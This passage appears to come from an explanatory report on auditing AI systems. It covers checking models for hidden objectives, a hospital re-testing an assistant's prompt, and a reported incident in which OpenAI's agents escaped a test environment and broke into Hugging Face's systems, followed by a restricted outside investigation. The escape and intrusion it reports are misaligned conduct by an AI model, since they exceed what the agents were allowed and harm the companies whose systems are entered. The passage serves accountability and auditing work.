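| Does it have a hidden objective? | Occasionally a clue, such as an invented citation | Investigate the model, if possible with its weights and training data |

For the policy question, the hospital could add POL-03 to the prompt saved in record 50213 and see whether the assistant then asked about kidney disease. It would need to repeat the test with other patients and wordings, because one good answer may be luck.

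Outside investigators can't always run such tests. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. However complete the records they saw, they could not test whether that model would do the same thing again in a similar situation.
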